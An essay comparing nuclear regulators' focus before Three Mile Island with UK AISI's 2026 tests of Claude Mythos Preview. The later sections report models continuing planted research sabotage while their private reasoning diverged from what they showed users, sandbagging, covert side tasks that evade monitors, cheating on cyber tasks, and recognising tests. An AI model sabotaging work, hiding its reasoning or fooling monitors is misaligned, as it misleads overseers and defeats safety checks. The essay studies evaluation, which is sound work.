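A nuclear plant splits uranium atoms to boil water, and the steam drives turbines. Splitting the atoms also produces radioactive material. In *Three Mile Island* (2004), J. Samuel Walker, who was the NRC's historian, describes a large release of this material as the chief danger of nuclear power. Preventing a severe accident mostly means keeping the core covered with water.

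A reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down, because its radioactive material keeps giving off heat. That heat is roughly 6 percent of full power at first and still more than 1 percent an hour later. In Three Mile Island's second reactor, known as TMI-2, 1 percent was about 28 megawatts, enough to boil away the water around the fuel and then melt the fuel. A loss-of-coolant accident is any event in which the water escapes faster than the normal supply can replace it.

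In reactors like TMI-2, the cooling water is kept at about 150 times atmospheric pressure so that it stays liquid at around 600 degrees Fahrenheit. If a pipe three feet wide breaks, the pressure collapses, much of the water flashes to steam, and the core can be nearly dry within a minute. Storage tanks and large low-pressure pumps then have to refill it. Nobody could respond fast enough, so the equipment does everything automatically.

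With a small leak, the pressure may stay too high for the large pumps to force water in. The plant then depends on smaller high-pressure pumps, and the core may take an hour or more to dry out. During that time, the operators can help or make things worse.

### What the regulators became good at

When utilities began ordering much larger reactors in the mid-1960s, some experts worried that safety equipment might fail in the worst case. Early in 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on an electrically heated nine-inch model core. Steam blocked the emergency water, and about 90 percent of it ran out through the simulated break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in important ways, but the result made it hard for the AEC to keep saying that the systems would work.

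The AEC issued interim standards that summer and held public hearings, which ran on and off from January 1972 to July 1973 and filled more than 22,000 pages of transcript. Critics of nuclear power questioned the AEC's witnesses, and some scientists from its own laboratories testified that they doubted the official calculations. The final rule, announced in December 1973, required utilities to show by calculation that the fuel's metal casing would stay below 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. They had to consider only enough breaks of different sizes to be confident they had found the most severe.

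Manufacturers and regulators wrote and checked large computer programs for these calculations. The government also built a small working reactor in Idaho, the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility, so researchers could drain its cooling water on purpose. Planning began in 1963, and the first test with a nuclear core took place in December 1978.

This work gave the quick, clear feedback that Levinthal and March associate with exploitation. A cooling calculation produced a temperature that a reviewer could compare with the limit the same day. Reviewers had no comparable figure for how likely a tired crew was to misunderstand its instruments.

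The licensing of TMI-2 shows which questions got attention. Opponents argued that the evacuation plans were unworkable and that an airliner bound for Harrisburg's airport, three miles away, might hit the plant. In September 1978, the commissioners let the license stand but asked for more information on the chance of a crash worse than the plant could withstand. Walker recounts that the reactor had at least twenty emergency shutdowns in the year after it got its license, as well as problems with major valves, feedwater pumps and the emergency cooling system. New plants often had such trouble. The backup equipment worked as designed, so the NRC found the plant's performance satisfactory.

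### Warnings about smaller accidents

The NRC's own research provided the best evidence that it was concentrating on the wrong accident. The NRC calls its 1975 Reactor Safety Study, directed by Norman Rasmussen of MIT, the world's first full-scale probabilistic risk assessment. Such a study lists the events that could start an accident, estimates how often each occurs, and multiplies that frequency by the chances that pumps, valves and people then fail.

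Rasmussen's team estimated that a large pipe break would occur about once in 10,000 years of operating a reactor, and a hole between half an inch and two inches across about once in 1,000. For 70 reactors, roughly the number then running in the United States, that means a large break about every 140 years and a small one about every 14. The team also found that small leaks, interruptions to normal operation and human error contributed much of the risk of a core melting.

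Critics attacked the study for understating its uncertainties, and the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In September 1978, six months before the accident, the group agreed that the uncertainties were understated but defended the method. It added that the study had shown that small leaks and human error were important, and that the NRC was not giving them enough priority in its research or regulation.

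An actual event had already shown how a gauge could mislead operators. On September 24, 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor, like TMI-2's, was made by Babcock & Wilcox. A gauge seemed to show plenty of water, so the operators cut back the emergency pumps. After about 20 minutes, they realized that the valve was open, and they closed a second valve behind it. The reactor had been running at only 9 percent power, and the fuel was unharmed.

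Several people understood what this meant:

- Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, wrote in February 1978 that the same mistake at full power could well have uncovered the core. He proposed new instructions on when operators could safely cut back the pumps. Colleagues questioned the wording, and the company had not sent the instructions to its customers when the accident happened.
- Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned utility, had worked out independently that the gauge could mislead operators during a very small leak. His analysis reached the manufacturer in 1978.
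- Sanford Israel, on the NRC's staff, described the gauge problem in a memo in January 1978. It circulated among reviewers of new plants and did not reach the operators of existing ones.
- James Creswell, an NRC inspector, spent more than a year raising concerns about Davis-Besse. He finally got a meeting with two commissioners on March 22, 1979, six days before the accident.

A near miss is useful only if someone with authority has the job of learning from it. Before Three Mile Island, the NRC received thousands of event reports a year but had no office dedicated to looking for patterns in them.

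### March 28, 1979

1. At about 4 a.m., the pumps supplying water to TMI-2's steam generators stopped. The turbine shut down, pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened to let steam out, and the reactor shut itself down. All of this took less than ten seconds and was what the designers had intended.
2. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve was shut. The light showed only whether the valve was receiving an electrical signal to open.
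3. Two minutes in, the high-pressure pumps started automatically and began adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute.
4. The operators watched the water level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling system. The leak was at the top of this tank, so water rose into it even as the system as a whole was losing water. Their training had stressed that they must never let the tank fill completely. Within five minutes, they turned off one pump and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.
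5. Steam collected in the cooling system, and the main circulation pumps began to shake. The operators had turned off all of them by 5:41 a.m. to prevent damage. The top of the core was soon out of the water.
6. At 6:22 a.m., a supervisor who had recently arrived had a backup valve closed, which stopped the leak. By then, more than 32,000 gallons had escaped, over a third of the reactor's cooling water. It took most of the day to restore steady cooling.

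The steel vessel around the core held, and the public received very little radiation.

The control room made the operators' job harder. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. The gauges for the tank catching the leaking water would have shown that the valve was open, but they were on the back of the main panels. No instrument showed how much water was in the reactor vessel. The operators had never practiced for the combination they faced that morning, a rising water level in the pressurizer together with falling pressure, because their training simulator couldn't reproduce it.

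### What the inquiries found

President Carter appointed a commission chaired by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The commission concluded in October 1979 that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor if people had not interfered with it, and that the basic problems lay with people and organizations. It found those problems in the manufacturer, the utility and the NRC at least as much as in the four men on duty.

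The Kemeny Commission described a "preoccupation" with large breaks. Regulators had naturally begun by asking what the worst equipment failure would be. They studied it diligently and came to assume that if a plant could survive that failure, lesser accidents needed little analysis. The NRC also closely reviewed only the equipment it classified as "safety-related." This excluded the relief valve, although such valves had already stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants.

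The NRC hired a lawyer, Mitchell Rogovin, to run a second inquiry. His report, published in January 1980, said that the NRC had virtually ignored operator training, the management of utilities, and human factors engineering, the design of equipment and procedures to suit what people can reliably do. The NRC's main licensing office had no human factors unit. Its manual for reviewing a plant had seventeen chapters, none about whether people could use the control room.

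The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, later said the industry had carried over older practices because they had worked before. Everyone assumed they would work equally well in nuclear plants, until the accident showed that they did not.

The Kemeny Commission also noticed that years of operation without harm to the public had turned a belief that plants were safe into a conviction. This is the overconfidence that Levinthal and March expected where failures are very rare: "Experience probably makes nuclear safety engineers over-confident and scientific researchers under-confident." (Great discoveries are rare too, so researchers see mostly disappointments.)

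The Reactor Safety Study estimated the risk of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor each year. If an industry had run its reactors for a total of 400 years without a meltdown, even a competent engineer would be badly mistaken to take that record as strong evidence that the risk was so low. The chance of such a record is 98 percent at the estimated risk, but it is still 82 percent if the risk is ten times higher and 45 percent if it is forty times higher.

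Levinthal and March had no measurements of anyone's confidence, and their remark only partly fits the NRC. The agency had experience with stuck valves and misled operators, though not with meltdowns.

### Why protection against the largest break wasn't enough

Before 1979, it was reasonable to think that a plant able to survive the largest break could survive a smaller one. Engineers often design for the heaviest load, since a bridge that can carry a truck can carry a bicycle. Even TMI-2 had enough pumping capacity. Its leak averaged about 225 gallons a minute, and its high-pressure pumps could supply more than four times that.

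The reasoning fails because a small leak is a different kind of accident. It requires different pumps, since the tanks and low-pressure pumps used for a large break can't inject water while the pressure is high. It also lasts long enough for operators to intervene. Calculations for a large break could ignore the operators because the accident would be over before they did much. Using the same calculations for a small leak meant assuming that the operators would leave the pumps running, which they did not do at Davis-Besse or TMI-2.

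Designing for large breaks may even have encouraged the mistake. An operator who expects a loss-of-coolant accident to be violent, with pressure and water level falling together, has less reason to suspect one when the level is rising.

### Was it a competency trap?

The regulators' skill plainly grew through use, which meets the first test. The AEC had little confidence in its large-break calculations in 1971, and by 1978 the NRC had a detailed rule, staff who had spent years applying it, and a test reactor. But critics forced some of this practice on the regulators by making emergency cooling their main line of attack, so the AEC had to become good at defending it.

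The evidence that a better alternative existed, the second test, is unusually strong. Human factors engineering had been an established field in military aviation since the Second World War. The utilities' research institute published a critical review of five control rooms in 1976, and the NRC paid the Aerospace Corporation for a study of control-room design, finished in 1977. The cheapest alternative was Dunn's new instruction to operators, which needed no new equipment. These alternatives would not have replaced the work on large breaks, which was worth doing, but shifting some effort from that work to them would very probably have made plants safer.

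The third test is whether the skill itself kept the regulators from trying the alternative, and here there are several other explanations.

Hindsight makes the warnings about Davis-Besse stand out, because we know that the same kind of valve later stuck at Three Mile Island. The NRC's staff had to pick them out from thousands of reports on other subjects. They also had good reasons to focus on other problems, such as a 1975 fire that had disabled much of the safety equipment at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. That is a fair excuse for overlooking one memo, but it doesn't explain why the NRC gave small leaks and human error so little priority for more than three years after its own study had singled them out.

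Another explanation is the culture that the NRC inherited. The AEC had promoted nuclear power as well as regulating it, and most of the NRC's first staff came from there. The Kemeny Commission thought that the old attitude survived and that the NRC sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. Politicians pushed in the same direction. President Nixon complained in 1973 about how long it took to build a plant, and the next two administrations sent Congress proposals to speed up licensing, although none passed. This helps to explain why the NRC was slow to act on bad news from operating plants, but not why it was so much more demanding about large breaks than about small leaks.

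Industry resistance is also only a partial explanation. Utilities complained bitterly about changing requirements, and one manager said in 1975 that regulation would "strangle" the industry. Utilities would certainly have fought an order to rebuild their control rooms, but they had little reason to oppose a one-page warning about a misleading gauge.

That leaves the belief that planning for the largest pipe break also covered smaller ones. In *Three Mile Island* (1980), Congress's audit agency, then called the General Accounting Office, compared eight investigations of the accident and reported that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time but considered most of them unimportant, given its strategy. Levitt and March would count such a strategy as a routine, and years of successful licensing had rewarded it. Still, the staff could have held this belief without being especially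 skilled at anything.

Under the equal-practice test, a competency trap is a plausible but unproven part of the explanation. Reviewers who had spent as much time watching crews in simulators as checking temperatures would probably have taken Davis-Besse more seriously. The NRC took up human factors after 1979, but by then it also had new orders and more money, so we can't tell how much its lack of practice had been holding it back.

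The case for Kaplan's law of the instrument is stronger, because the evidence is in the NRC's documents. The agency's rule defined the problem as finding the most severe break, its equipment categories left out the relief valve, and its review manual had no chapter on the people in the control room. All three described safety in terms of what engineers could calculate or inspect.

### What changed afterward

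In May 1979, the NRC set up a task force to draw lessons from the accident. The NRC's *TMI-2 Lessons Learned Task Force Final Report* describes it as a team of engineers and scientists from the agency's own offices. Their recommendations nevertheless went well beyond pipes and pumps, to control-room design and the way the NRC classified equipment.

In 1980, the NRC created a Division of Human Factors Safety within its licensing office. Its first director, Stephen Hanauer, had led the AEC's task force on emergency cooling in 1971. The NRC also sought outside expertise from the Human Factors Society, a professional association, which chose a study group and spent 18 months on a long-range plan. Carlyle Michelson, whose warning had gone unheeded, became the first head of a separate new office that analyzed reports from operating plants.

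New rules then required utilities to install instruments that showed whether the relief valve was really open and how close the cooling water was to boiling. Utilities also had to review their control rooms for design faults and put an adviser with engineering training on every shift. Operators needed higher marks to pass their licensing exams, and new emergency procedures let them respond to what they could see, without first diagnosing the accident. Researchers in Idaho began using their test reactor to study small leaks, so some of the skill built up for large breaks was still useful.

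According to the NRC's *Section 4 Human Factors Issues*, the agency's later program covered the tasks in the original action plan and others that the staff had identified while carrying those out. This fits Levinthal and March's point that judging a field takes some competence in it. But the new competence was easy to lose, and the NRC had to rebuild its human factors research a few years after cutting it sharply in the mid-1980s.

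The evidence that the reforms worked is encouraging but indirect. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to about one by the mid-1990s. No American power reactor has melted down since 1979, in more than 4,000 reactor-years. The chance of that record would be about 0.03 percent if the annual risk per reactor had stayed at 1 in 500, and about 14 percent if the risk were 1 in 2,000. The industry may have become safer, or it may have been unlucky in 1979. The effects of the NRC's reforms are also hard to separate from those of the industry's own reforms, since the industry founded its own inspection body in December 1979 and had financial reasons to keep plants running smoothly.

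Davis-Besse provided a more direct test on June 9, 1985, when its steam generators lost their entire water supply. An operator trying to start the backup supply pressed the wrong two buttons on a confusing panel and shut that supply off. The relief valve also stuck open again, but this time an operator closed the valve behind it almost at once, and the core stayed covered.

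## Two tests of one AI model: can it attack a network, and would it sabotage research?

Institutes that test AI models run capability evaluations, which test what a model can do when pushed to do its best, and propensity evaluations, which test what it tends to do when it could act otherwise. Propensity is harder to measure, just as a crew's judgment was harder for the nuclear reviewers to check than a fuel temperature.

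In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published two tests of Claude Mythos Preview, one of whether it could attack a network and one of whether it would sabotage research. The American company Anthropic had announced the model on April 7, but gave it only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity because it was so much more capable than its predecessors. Newer models have since overtaken it.

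### Attacking a simulated network

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that people or AI models can attack without harming anyone. AISI built one called The Last Ones, which imitates a company's network. The model starts with access to the network and must reach sensitive data in a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do this.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. A model's score depends on how far it gets. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps over ten attempts, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in three of its ten attempts.

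Those three attempts raise the average a good deal. They account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps completed, so the other seven attempts averaged about 18 steps, not far above Opus 4.6's average. The steps may also differ in difficulty, so 22 out of 32 doesn't mean that the model did 69 percent of the work.

To find out what an attacker could do with a model, testers need to measure its best performance. Models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, so a token limit works much like a time limit. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million. A tester who stopped every attempt at 10 million would have concluded that no model could complete the attack. AISI therefore treats a score that is still rising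 at the limit as a lower bound. For a later cyber exercise, AISI also gave models internet access and switched off the filters developers normally use to block dangerous behavior, to better match the conditions of a capable attacker.

The range was also easier than many real networks because nobody was defending it and actions that would have set off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. The model failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computing part, so the failure is little evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems.

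By May, AISI had tested a newer version of the same model. It finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The best models also succeeded almost every time on the longest of AISI's smaller cyber tasks, so AISI began building harder tests with active defenses. Cyber testers could see within weeks that their tests were becoming too easy and what they should build next, which is the kind of feedback that favors exploitation.

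### 297 chances to sabotage research

A company that uses an AI model for safety research trusts it with work that could restrict that model or its successors. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes a test of whether models would secretly do such work badly. AISI tested Mythos Preview and three other Anthropic models, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, in 297 scenarios. In each one, the model had to complete a research task on its own, as though working inside an AI company.

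*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) explains how AISI built the scenarios for an earlier round of tests. The scenarios varied in the goal of the research, the method, whether the research would change the model under test or a different one, and whether the model worked alone or with a user. One combination would have a model write training data to make itself less inclined toward self-preservation. The model could do the job well, refuse openly, or sabotage the work by pretending to cooperate while writing data that it expected to fail.

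A second AI model simulates the rest of the company. It writes the users' messages and makes up the output of software tools, and it can rewind the conversation to try a different approach. On its own, the second model sometimes invented suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake output. The researchers therefore studied how Claude Code, a real coding assistant, communicates with Anthropic's servers, and copied its tools and the way it manages information.

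An AI grader then looks for sabotage, and people check what it flags. In the earlier round, every flagged case they checked was a false alarm, mostly because the model had given a reasonable justification for doing less than its best. The researchers also found it hard to tune the grader because they had no confirmed cases of sabotage to tune it on.

In the April test, AISI found no spontaneous sabotage by any of the four models. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused a task, whereas some earlier models had refused often. (Sonnet 4.5 once declined to help an AISI researcher format the descriptions of the test scenarios because the research involved deception or the measurement of harmful capabilities.) A model can't sabotage a task it refuses, so finding no sabotage is more informative when the model accepts the work.

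AISI also tested whether models would continue sabotage that was already under way. Another model produced realistic records of an AI system starting to sabotage its research. AISI cut these off at various points and had the model under test continue as though the earlier work were its own. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7 percent of the time, Sonnet 4.6 did so 4 percent of the time, Opus 4.6 did so 3 percent of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did.

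Mythos Preview was also more likely to disguise what it was doing. In 65 percent of the cases where it continued the sabotage and the earlier record included reasoning about the sabotage, its private reasoning didn't match the work it presented to the user. The figure for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 was 5 to 8 percent. AISI doesn't know what causes the difference.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* calls this a troubling pattern. The pattern is weaker evidence than spontaneous sabotage would be, because the testers supplied the start of the sabotage. But the situation is plausible, since a company that uses several models might have one take over another's unfinished work. Researchers don't yet know whether a model that continues sabotage is also more likely to begin it.

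### What a clean result means if the model knows it's a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can change how it behaves. One of the two ways Souly and colleagues measured it was to count how often models mentioned that they might be in a test. An early version of Opus 4.5 did so in 17 percent of cases when it reasoned in writing before acting, compared with 36 percent for Sonnet 4.5.

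The researchers also asked models to tell test records from records of AISI staff using Claude Code for their own work. When the test tasks were ordinary, the best model was right 62 percent of the time, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Models did much better when the tasks offered a chance for sabotage, often by identifying the work as unusually sensitive. The researchers couldn't make these tasks look routine, even though the surroundings were realistic. In April, AISI found that all four models could reliably identify its scenarios as tests when asked.

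Counting how often a model mentions being tested can miss awareness that it doesn't put into words. GPT-5 never mentioned being in a test, but AISI had no access to its full reasoning. Anthropic has since reported significant rates of evaluation awareness in a later model, Mythos 5, which didn't always mention it.

A model that can recognize a test won't necessarily behave differently in one. In Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), researchers suppressed the patterns inside Mythos Preview associated with recognizing a test. The model became modestly more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions, but its deception and attempts to gain power changed little. Anthropic relies mainly on records of its own staff using the model for real work, where there is no test to recognize. But those records contain fewer extreme situations, which might be the only ones where a model misbehaves.

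How much testers can learn from finding no sabotage depends on whether the model recognizes the tests. For example, suppose testers think there is a 10 percent chance that a model is a saboteur, meaning it would sabotage 5 percent of such tasks when it doesn't recognize a test and none when it does. They run 297 separate scenarios and find no sabotage.

| Scenarios the saboteur recognizes as tests | Chance that it passes all 297 | Chance that the model is a saboteur, after a clean result |
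|---|---|---|
| none | about 1 in 4 million | practically zero |
| 90% | 23% | 2.4% |
| 99% | 86% | 8.7% |

If the saboteur recognizes nearly every scenario as a test, the testers learn little from a clean result. They could add scenarios, but to cut the saboteur's chance of passing to 5 percent, they would need 59 if it recognized none of them and about 6,000 if it recognized 99 percent. These figures assume that the saboteur recognizes each scenario by chance, independently of the others. If all the scenarios share the same giveaway, no number of them will be enough. AISI says it can't rule out that the models behaved differently because they knew they were being tested.

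### How the two tests differ

| | Cyber range | Sabotage scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can the model carry out an attack when told to? | Would the model undermine work that it was told to do well? |
| Adversary | A person who uses the model | The model itself |
| What testers look for | Completion of steps that they set in advance | Poor work that was deliberate |
| Feedback | Quick and clear, step by step | Slow, because people have to interpret the record, and often unclear |
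| Effect of evaluation awareness | Usually small, unless the model hides its ability | Can make a dangerous model look safe |
| Skills that matter most | Network security, software engineering, getting a model's best performance | Experimental design, AI research, judging a model's reasoning and knowing how training shapes behavior |

In both tests, a single confirmed case can establish the danger, but a run of negative results can't rule it out. Negative results are more useful on the cyber range. When a model stops at step 18, testers learn how far it can get, and they can raise the budget to see whether it gets further. But a model that commits no sabotage in 297 scenarios scores zero whether it is trustworthy or waiting for a better opportunity.

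Capability tests have this problem too, because a model can deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. In one case Anthropic found, Mythos Preview had several unfairly good answers to a research task and submitted a worse one to look less suspicious. To measure what a model can do, testers therefore have to assume something about what it is inclined to do.

Propensity testers can get clearer feedback by creating the problem themselves. Anthropic has run four exercises in which its auditors examined models that researchers had deliberately made to misbehave. These serve a similar purpose to the nuclear regulators' test reactor in Idaho. By Anthropic's account, the audits detected misalignment in the first three exercises but missed it in the fourth, where the model put faults into computer code only after working through several sessions with the same memory file. An audit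 that misses planted misbehavior gives testers something definite to improve, but it doesn't show them how closely that misbehavior resembles what might arise by accident.

### When a low score is enough

If a model can't do anything dangerous, an institute doesn't need to know what the model would try to do. AISI defines a safety case as a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular setting. One kind, which AISI calls an inability argument, holds that the system isn't capable enough to pose an unacceptable risk. Anyone who offers a low capability score as evidence of safety is making this argument.

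A model that can't break into a network can't help a criminal do it, and it can't do it on its own initiative either. An institute therefore has good reason to begin with capability evaluations, because one well-designed test can address both misuse and misalignment without anyone having to establish what the model would choose to do.

The argument that a model is unable to attack a network holds only until models improve. According to AISI, the best models in 2024 could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks. By April 2026, Mythos Preview was succeeding on 73 percent of AISI's expert-level tasks, which no model had been able to complete before April 2025. Once Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones, the argument no longer held for small, weakly defended networks. It could still hold for well-defended networks, which the range didn't represent.

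Anthropic's case that Mythos Preview is safe also depends partly on the model being unable to misbehave in secret. In one test, a model has to complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. Earlier models almost never managed this when they reasoned at length in writing, but Mythos Preview did about 3.8 percent of the time. It couldn't reliably keep a password secret over a long conversation. Anthropic concluded that the model probably couldn't carry out complex covert tasks reliably, but had only moderate confidence in this, partly because the model might have been underperforming on purpose. Anthropic later described Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models it had tested at controlling its written reasoning and completing covert side tasks.

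Better behavior doesn't necessarily make up for the lost protection. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, yet assessed its risk as very low overall but higher than that of earlier models. Anthropic compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads clients up more dangerous climbs.

Once a model is capable enough to be misused, a developer can still rely on safeguards such as request filters and identity checks. But AISI's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* points out that misuse safeguards aren't designed to resist intentional subversion by a misaligned model. For misalignment, the developer needs evidence about what the model tends to do, or controls that would hold even if the model tried to defeat them. Both take time to develop, so Levinthal and March's inventory problem applies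 here too.

### What cyber testers already know how to do

The two jobs are less separate than the table suggests. AISI lists both its sabotage evaluations and an automated method for getting past the safeguards on the best-defended AI systems, published in February 2026, as work by its Red Team. A red team tries to make a system fail before an enemy does. Professional red-teamers are used to distrusting results that show no problems and looking for the case that nobody thought of. They would need to suspect the model as well as its users, but security specialists already have to consider insiders who abuse their access, and the sabotage scenarios treat an AI model as that kind of insider.

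Building realistic test environments is another shared skill. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes how AISI moved from adapting public hacking puzzles to building its own ranges, with several operating systems and realistic network layouts. Copying Claude Code for the sabotage scenarios required similar engineering. However, a cyber range is realistic enough if it presents the obstacles an attacker would meet, even if the model knows it is a test, whereas a sabotage scenario also has to convince the model that it is real.

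Engineers who build secure test environments can help with that too. In April 2026, AISI reported that an AI agent inside one of its isolated test systems had identified the institute by name and worked out who was operating it, despite initial measures to prevent this. Finding and closing such leaks is ordinary security work and would remove some of the clues models use to recognize a test.

Both kinds of tester also read transcripts, which record what a model wrote and did. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, which describes AISI's work, points out that a pass rate shows what a model achieved but not how. Two models with similar scores may differ in how often they take disruptive actions or misreport their progress.

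Transcripts of cyber tests have already provided direct evidence of what models are inclined to do. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, every model AISI checked sometimes tried to complete cyber tasks by breaking the rules or going outside the task. Mythos Preview did so in 7.8 percent of test runs and GPT-5.4 in 14.1 percent, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Cheating didn't consistently rise or fall with capability. When AISI asked the models about their conduct afterward, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time.

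These models cheated without being told to, even though they were obviously being tested. The cyber tests therefore revealed a kind of misbehavior that the sabotage scenarios weren't designed to detect. The cheating doesn't contradict the clean result on sabotage, because breaking rules to complete a task is different from secretly spoiling it. But it shows that an institute can learn about misalignment from tests it designed to assess misuse, if its staff read more than the scores.

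Developers already let AISI test unreleased models and switch off some filters for cyber evaluations. Sabotage tests depend on the same cooperation and also benefit from access to the model's full reasoning, which AISI had for the Anthropic models in its earlier study but not for GPT-5.

The two tests use largely the same statistics, so someone who can plan one can plan the other. If a model succeeds in three of ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 7 and 65 percent. A tester would need about 460 independent runs of each model to distinguish a 7 percent rate of continued sabotage from a 3 percent rate by the usual standards of reliability.

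An institute with a strong cyber team would therefore have something to build on. It would most need to add people who know AI safety research well enough to recognize bad work and judge whether the model could have done better. The designers of a cyber range know the correct route before the model starts, but in safety research a sensible shortcut, an honest mistake and a deliberate failure can all produce the same disappointing experiment.

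## The British and American AI institutes since 2023

The British and American governments both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, and in April 2024 the two institutes agreed to test models together. Both have since dropped "safety" from their names. The British institute, AISI, now has several teams working on misalignment, whereas the American one, CAISI, has published very little on it. If skill in testing for misuse crowds out expertise in misalignment, the effect should be visible in at least one of them.

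### How the crowding out would work

Nobody seems to have published the full argument, so it is best treated as an inference from the work of Levitt, Levinthal and March. It goes like this:

1. Misuse tests give quick, clear results that ministers value. A minister can easily grasp that a model broke into a simulated company network.
2. Those results bring the institute money, staff and access to models. It spends them on more security specialists, harder cyber ranges and better software for running them.
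3. Staff start to describe misalignment in terms their tools can handle. The question of whether a model would try to escape human control becomes whether it could copy itself to another computer.
4. The restated question seems to need security engineers, so the institute doesn't recruit other specialists, such as people who study how training shapes a model's behavior.
5. Nothing looks wrong until a model misbehaves in a way the tests weren't built to detect. By then it is too late to find the missing experts.

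Kaplan's law of the instrument describes restating the question to suit the tools. The rest is a competency trap, which leads to the inventory problem.

Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, came close to parts of this argument in *Reflections on AISI*, written in 2026 as he prepared to leave. He placed risks on a spectrum from those already present to those yet to appear. Where developers agree on the threat and have built defenses, as with safeguards against biological misuse, AISI can concentrate on breaking those defenses. People disagree widely about whether and how AI systems might escape control, and Irving called alignment "subtler still." He also thought success in government was somewhat self-reinforcing, because a team that gets results tends to be given more freedom. He meant this as encouragement, though, and he wanted governments to work on both kinds of risk.

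### AISI's early work

AISI's first published tests fit the start of the argument. In May 2024, it reported what leading models could do in cyber, chemical and biological tasks and as autonomous agents, and how well their safeguards worked. Later that year, it and the American institute jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

But AISI also took up loss of control early. In August 2024 it announced on its blog that it would sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed, focusing on loss of control and autonomy. Three months earlier, its technical team had just over 30 researchers, and AISI had been testing models for less than a year. It therefore had little time to become so skilled at misuse testing that it neglected other work.

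AISI worked on misuse, loss of control and alignment in the months after its name changed in February 2025, although the change had looked like a narrowing. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* connected the new name with a wider move from "safety" to "security" in both countries. At a summit in Paris that month, the US vice president, JD Vance, had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety." AISI published its approach to both misuse and loss of control in March, a paper on controlling AI agents in April, and an alignment agenda in May. By June, it was advertising for a manager for what it called a new alignment team.

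### Was misalignment restated as a question of capability?

AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, is the best evidence for the argument. Three of its six risk areas mainly concern misuse: cyberattacks, other crime, and science that could help people make weapons. Loss of control comes under a fourth, autonomous systems, and even that area's short description begins with "misuse of AI systems escalating out of control."

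The autonomous systems team had broken down loss of control into the abilities a model would need and was building tests for them. Its 50-task benchmark tested whether a model could copy itself across the internet. The cyber team had more than 80 automated evaluations. Propensity evaluations, covering self-preservation and attempts to undermine controls, were still future work.

Starting with capability was sensible, since showing that a model is unable to cause harm addresses misalignment as well as misuse. The agenda also described two teams that start from the possibility that a model is misaligned. The control team studies whether monitoring and restrictions would prevent harm even if a model tried to cause it, and the alignment team studies how to build models that wouldn't try.

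The alignment team's first projects had little in common with cyber testing. One was based on debate, a training method in which AI systems argue about a question and honesty is meant to be the winning strategy. A known flaw is that a dishonest system can quickly produce a convoluted argument that an honest one would need exponentially longer to refute. Fixing it takes complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much computation a problem requires.

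*UK AISI's Alignment Team*, a fuller account of the agenda, explains how the team planned to find such expertise. The team would break proposals for aligning AI into smaller problems in existing fields, then fund specialists who weren't yet working on alignment. It asked to hear from complexity theorists, game theorists and cognitive scientists, among others. This is the opposite of the failure to recruit that one would expect from the crowding-out argument.

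Kaplan's law may apply to the alignment team too. Irving, who led the team, was lead author on the 2018 paper that proposed debate, so the team started with a tool its leader already knew well. One reader of the agenda didn't expect debate to work but thought many of the smaller problems were worth solving anyway. The team said it expected to broaden its approach, and by 2026 Irving was describing alignment research as a portfolio of bets, none very likely to succeed alone.

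### Who does the misalignment testing?

In November 2025, AISI's Red Team, which had specialized in breaking safeguards against misuse, began publishing misalignment tests of new models. The alignment group's acting lead, Robert Kirk, had most recently worked on misuse, according to *UKAISI Red-Team*, a page from MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers.

That could mean that misuse testers had taken over the question, or that their skills transferred well. Kirk's background favors the second explanation. His doctorate was on how language models and other AI systems generalize from their training, which is central to misalignment. Xander Davies, who leads the wider Red Team, had founded a student AI safety group at Harvard. Some of AISI's staff therefore specialize in both misuse and misalignment, while the crowding-out argument assumes that these are separate groups of people.

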